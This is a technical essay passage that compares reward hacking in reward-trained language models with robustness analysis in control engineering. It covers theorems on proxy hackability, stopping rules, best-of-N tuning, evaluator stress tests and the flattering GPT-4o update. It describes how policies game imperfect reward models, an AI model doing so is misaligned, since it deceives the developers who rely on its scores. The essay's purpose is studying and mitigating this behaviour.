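Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. Wang and Huang assume that the agent acts as if a measured quality were worth $\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i$ and an unmeasured one $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Here $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the length penalty above. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. They prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than under the ideal division, and that total value is always below the ideal.

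For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation measures only the first, with $r_1=w_1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the first and 20 percent on the second. This produces 5 percent less total value than an even split.

This loss comes from assuming, in addition to the axioms, that some qualities have no weight in the evaluation. A single score equal to $\sum_i w_iq_i$ is a one-dimensional evaluation, so it satisfies the second axiom, but it gives the agent exactly the right incentives. A reward model's score is also a single number, and in principle it can depend on every quality that matters.

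Fixing the total amount of effort is a strong assumption too, because it means one quality can improve only at the expense of another. Suppose the agent in the example split its effort evenly before training, and training multiplies its total effort by 2.5. The unmeasured quality then gets 20 percent of 2.5, or 0.5, the same as before. Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one, so by their standard it is still hacking its reward, even though the measured quality has improved and the unmeasured one hasn't declined.

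Their second main result concerns agents that use tools. For an agent with $T$ tools, they assume at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ qualities, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than $T^2$, the share of qualities it covers falls toward zero. The result assumes that every quality needs its own evaluator, but a single test of the finished product can cover many qualities.

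Wang and Huang's model doesn't imply their conclusion that reward hacking gets worse without limit as coverage falls. In the square-root example with many equally valuable qualities, the loss peaks at 5.7 percent when the evaluation covers a third of them. As coverage falls further, the loss shrinks toward zero, because an agent that neglects nearly all the qualities equally is close to the ideal division again. The loss keeps growing only if the evaluation puts more and more weight on the few qualities it still measures.

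### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues proved that, unless the proxy or the true reward is constant, a proxy is unhackable across all randomized policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The theorem doesn't assume a fixed amount of optimization effort.

A policy can raise its score while lowering its true reward even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reward model scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 55 percent of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 0.55 in both score and true reward. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the average score to 0.6 but lowers the average true reward to 0.5. So removing a bias from a reward model will almost never make it unhackable, because any small error left in the scores allows such a switch.

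But a proxy can be hackable even if training never leads to a loss. In this example, a policy trained to maximize the score always gives the best answer. If the developer were choosing only among the three policies that each give one answer every time, the proxy would be unhackable, since it ranks them correctly.

### Is anything conserved?

In the Gaussian example from the audit theorem, the KL divergence behaves a little like Bode's integral. If length, confidence and quality are independent under the reference policy, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts in their averages. At $\beta=1$, the original reward model shifts each average by 1, for a total of 1.5 nats. Removing length from the reward eliminates the length bias without creating another, since the other two shifts stay at 1 and the divergence falls to 1 nat.

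Substitution appears if the developer then lowers $\beta$ until the policy has again moved by 1.5 nats. The shifts in confidence and quality both rise to 1.22, so the policy exploits the remaining bias more than before, but true quality also improves. If the developer also removes confidence from the reward, all 1.5 nats come from the shift in quality, which rises to 1.73.

Bode's integral holds for every stabilizing controller that meets its conditions, including the best one, so any reduction in log-sensitivity requires an increase at other frequencies. Bias substitution, by contrast, is only a tendency. It depends on how the biases are correlated in the reference policy's responses and on how the developer uses the KL divergence that a fix frees up. Lamparth and colleagues' classification includes successful mitigation, and mitigation succeeds for the first reference policy in their proof.

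## Testing a finished policy and deciding when to stop

A fix to a reward model can help one policy and harm another, so a developer has to test the resulting policy. Doyle likewise wrote in 1978 that designers of LQG controllers have to check the margins of each design.

### How engineers check a controller

An engineer can plot the loop transfer function $L$ as a curve in the complex plane, with one point for each frequency. On this Nyquist plot, the gain and phase margins each measure the distance to $-1$ in only one way. A disk margin, which Seiler and colleagues recommend, covers errors that combine gain and phase. In its symmetric version, the gain may rise or fall by the same factor, and the margin is

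$$\alpha=\frac{1}{\max_\omega\left|\tfrac12\,(S-T)\right|},$$

where $S$ is the sensitivity function and $T=L/(1+L)$. The loop then tolerates any gain between $(2-\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$ and the reciprocal of that number.

The loop from the first section, with a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees, has an $\alpha$ of 0.46. This guarantees stability for gains from 0.63 to 1.59, for phase errors up to 25.8 degrees, and for every combination of the two inside the same disk. Doyle's LQG controller at $q=\sigma=1$ has an $\alpha$ of 0.054, which guarantees stability for gains from 0.947 to 1.056 and phase errors up to 3.1 degrees. The usual requirement of a factor of 2 in gain corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.67.

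The calculation also identifies the error that destabilizes the loop. For the first loop, it is 23 percent more gain and 23 degrees more lag at 1.94 radians per second. Seiler and colleagues show how to build a stable filter that has exactly this effect at that frequency. The engineer can insert the filter into a detailed nonlinear simulation to see what happens at the point where the linear model starts to oscillate.

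Changing one parameter at a time in a simulation is less reliable. In the earlier loop with two uncertain actuators, an error in one actuator alone has to reach 200 percent to make the loop unstable, but 125 percent is enough if both are wrong.

A margin is sufficient only if the real errors are smaller than it. Seiler and colleagues note that a phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a hard disk controller that works below 2 to 3 radians per second, where the model matches the measured drives. A faster controller would need more. Engineers therefore calculate the disk margin at each frequency and compare it with the error they expect there.

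### Testing the policy directly

The simplest test of a policy is to sample its responses and have people judge them. With about 1,000 comparisons against the reference policy's answers, the developer can estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, whatever errors the reward model makes. The developer can also save checkpoints during training, test each one and keep the best.

If true reward follows Gao and colleagues' curves, a few checkpoints are enough to find a policy close to the best one. If one is saved at every doubling of the KL divergence, some checkpoint is always within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the KL divergence at which true reward peaks. That checkpoint achieves at least 96 percent of the maximum gain in true reward for best-of-N and 98 percent for reinforcement learning.

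Sampling is much less informative about rare failures. If 10,000 responses include no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that answers a billion prompts a day could give 300,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### Stopping before true reward can fall

Aouad and colleagues' rule sets a KL budget based on the amount of preference data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a stopping rule from a bound on how much the proxy reward differs from the true reward.

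A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. For a policy that gives one response to one prompt, this is the list of response probabilities. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which average reward rises fastest. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training that follows the proxy reward's direction starts inside the solid and moves in a straight line. True reward also rises along this line if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow it. After the turn, true reward may fall even though proxy reward still rises.

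Let $\theta$ be the largest possible angle between the two directions. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the true reward's direction is at most $\varphi+\theta$. True reward is certain to rise as long as this sum is below 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\varphi>\sin\theta$. The developer can observe $\cos\varphi$, because the score rises by $\|r\|\cos\varphi$ per unit of distance, where $\|r\|$ is the length of the proxy's direction vector. So training should stop when

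$$\frac{\text{gain in score}}{\text{distance moved}}<\|r\|\sin\theta .$$

Once the gain per unit of distance falls below this threshold, further optimization would lower the reward under at least one reward function within the allowed angle. On a path of steepest ascent, this gain never increases, so it stays below the threshold and there is no reason to resume. The policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any on the path.

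Suppose the preference model scores three answers 1, 0.8 and 0, but their true rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. Training starts from a policy that gives each answer a third of the time.

| Point on the path | Probabilities | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Turn | 0.56, 0.44, 0 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| End | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The score rises by 0.75 per unit of distance before the turn and by 0.14 after it. The angle between the rewards is 34 degrees, which makes the threshold 0.42. A developer who knows the angle stops at the turn, because 0.14 is below the threshold. One who wrongly believes that the angle is at most 10 degrees uses a threshold of 0.13 and continues to the end. If the scores were exactly right, stopping at the turn would lose 0.09 of true reward with no benefit.

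Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on 30,400 combinations of settings and rewards in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the combinations. The stopping rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the two rewards were close. In the roughly 80 percent of cases without a decline, stopping early couldn't improve the result.

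The experimenters constructed both reward functions, so they could calculate the angle between them. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer could estimate it from the amount of training data or from expert judgments. Too large an estimate only stops training sooner than necessary, but too small an estimate can lead to a result as bad as with no stopping rule.

The angle is also a poor measure for a language model because it ignores how often the reference policy gives each answer. In the earlier example with one odd answer in a million, the angle between score and true reward is 120 degrees if each kind of answer counts as one response. By this measure no optimization is safe, yet training with a KL penalty raises true reward from 0.10 to 0.97. The KL-penalized policy makes common good answers more likely long before the odd one becomes frequent, whereas steepest ascent would start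 raising the odd answer's probability immediately.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

In best-of-N, a developer can change the amount of optimization without retraining anything. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a method called HedgeTune for choosing that amount. It needs a set of responses that each have a reward model score and a trusted measure of true reward.

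The method first replaces each score by its rank $u$, from 0 to 1. Let $t(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at that rank. Best-of-N selects rank $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, so setting the derivative of the average true reward to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0 .$$

A slight increase in $N$ moves probability from ranks below $e^{-1/N}$ to ranks above it. At the solution, the gain from one group balances the loss from the other. HedgeTune estimates the integral from the labeled responses and solves for $N$.

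For example, if $t(u)=u-u^{99}$, true reward improves with rank up to about the 95th percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under best-of-N is

$$\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{N}{N+99},$$

which is highest at $N=\sqrt{99}$, or about 10 samples. It is 0.49 with one sample, 0.82 with 10, 0.49 again with 100, and 0.09 with 1,000.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as $N$ grows. The theorem fails for some bounded, non-negative true rewards, although Khalaf and colleagues state it for all of them. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if it ranks in the top 10 percent but outside the top 0.1 percent, or in the top millionth, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is then 0.10 for one sample, 0.93 for 30, 0.01 for 10,000 and nearly 1 for 10 million. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if $t(u)$ rises and then falls, as in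 the first example.

The method also tunes two variants of best-of-N. Soft best-of-N picks one of the samples at random, favoring higher scores by an adjustable amount, so a developer can draw many samples without optimizing as hard. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. With scores replaced by ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average rank, so it can imitate KL-penalized training at any strength.

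Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and true reward among the highest-scoring responses. When only the top 5 percent was reversed, tuned soft best-of-N had about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. Both methods drew the same number of samples, so ordinary best-of-N would get part of this benefit by drawing fewer.

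A more realistic test used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A larger reward model labeled the comparisons and supplied the true reward. The test covered 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each. All three methods could reach a peak in true reward and stop there. When the reward model was wrong throughout, the best choice was to use the reference policy unchanged.

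To do the same, a developer would need trusted labels for the highest-scoring responses. The winner of best-of-1,000 usually comes from about the top 0.1 percent of responses, and a random sample of 10,000 includes only about ten of those. If one response in a million is the odd answer, the sample would probably miss it, and the calculation would show no harm at any $N$. But best-of-N gives the odd answer 63 percent of the time when $N$ is one million. A developer can use labels more efficiently by scoring many responses automatically and having people label mostly the ones at the top.

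Changing how responses are scored may remove the need to find the number of samples at which accuracy peaks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a form of pessimism to best-of-N. With this change, accuracy on grade-school math kept improving as the number of samples grew, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then declined.

### Stress tests for evaluators

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) perturbs a policy's output and checks whether the score still makes sense, much as engineers perturb the plant in a simulation to check whether the controller still works. If a response loses its scoring advantage when its formatting changes but its meaning doesn't, the advantage came from the formatting. A separate check confirms that the meaning was unchanged.

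| | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labeled cases | 2,156 episodes in 15 environments | 1,200 responses in 4 tasks |
| Precision (share of flagged cases that were gaming) | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall (share of gaming cases flagged) | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| Effect of acting on the warnings | 54.6% less hacking | Human win rate up 8.3 points |

The language model tests also gave warnings before quality declined. But the reinforcement learning figures warrant caution, because the paper's first version reported the same three numbers for a set of six anomaly detectors and included no perturbation test.

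Precision also depends on how common gaming is. If half the language model cases involved gaming, the stated precision and recall imply that the test wrongly flags 27 percent of honest responses. At that rate, if only 1 percent of a policy's responses involve gaming, about 97 percent of the flags will be false alarms.

Other stress tests examine the evaluator alone. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five models that score the steps of mathematical reasoning, using 4,687 solutions. Adding steps inflated the scores of one Qwen model in 47.6 percent of cases, while Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to changes in position, which inflated its scores in 32.8 percent. Mitigations that covered more of these weaknesses also produced more false positives. *RubricRobustness* instead damages answers by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text, and checks whether the grader detects the damage.

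These tests need less labeling than HedgeTune because the designer knows in advance how each change should affect quality. But they cover only the changes someone thought to try, whereas a disk margin covers every error in the disk. Implementation choices can also determine a test's result without anyone noticing, as Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue about perturbation-based audits in *Auditing the Audit*.

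### Engineering practice and guarantees

Ben Recht, who co-wrote the certainty equivalence result, doubts that robustness comes from optimization theory. In *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), a post based on his lectures, he calls optimal control a useful way to organize a design with many adjustable gains. But he considers LQR's margins something of an illusion because of Doyle's counterexample. Most optimal control problems beyond LQR are too hard to solve exactly, and robust control adds its own computational and conceptual difficulties. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of work in simulation and pilot programs.

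A month later, in *Reticulating Splines* (2026), he described the limits of simulation. Controllers can exploit quirks of a simulator that the real world doesn't share, and engineers usually can't identify beforehand where a model has to be accurate. He also noted that data from a plant under feedback don't fully determine the plant.

A one-state example shows why this matters for testing. Let $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$ and $u_t=-0.7x_t$. The state halves at every step whether the plant has $a=1.2$ and $b=1$ or $a=1.9$ and $b=2$, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two plants. But if the engineer raises the controller gain from 0.7 to 1.5, the first plant remains stable and the second becomes unstable. Engineers can tell the plants apart by adding test signals to the input, and Recht reports that robotics students consistently find such careful measurement of the plant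 worthwhile. For a reward-trained policy, the equivalent is to label responses that the current policy rarely gives.

The case for guarantees starts from the same uncertainty. MIT's course text *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* explains that engineers can favor worst-case design without being pessimists, because they think the true distribution of what a system will face is hard to model. A simulation has to draw its tests from some model of that distribution. In *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, a talk on joint work with Recht and others, Matni argues that methods that learn from data need guarantees of stability, performance, robustness and safety. Theory can also show that more testing would be futile, as Stein's calculation did for the X-29's phase margin.

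Recht's position is more convincing for a plant that engineers can measure than for a reward-trained policy. A pilot program for an airplane reveals an oscillation even if nobody predicted it. OpenAI's A/B tests of the flattering GPT-4o update were also a kind of pilot program, but they were biased toward immediate approval, as the reward was.
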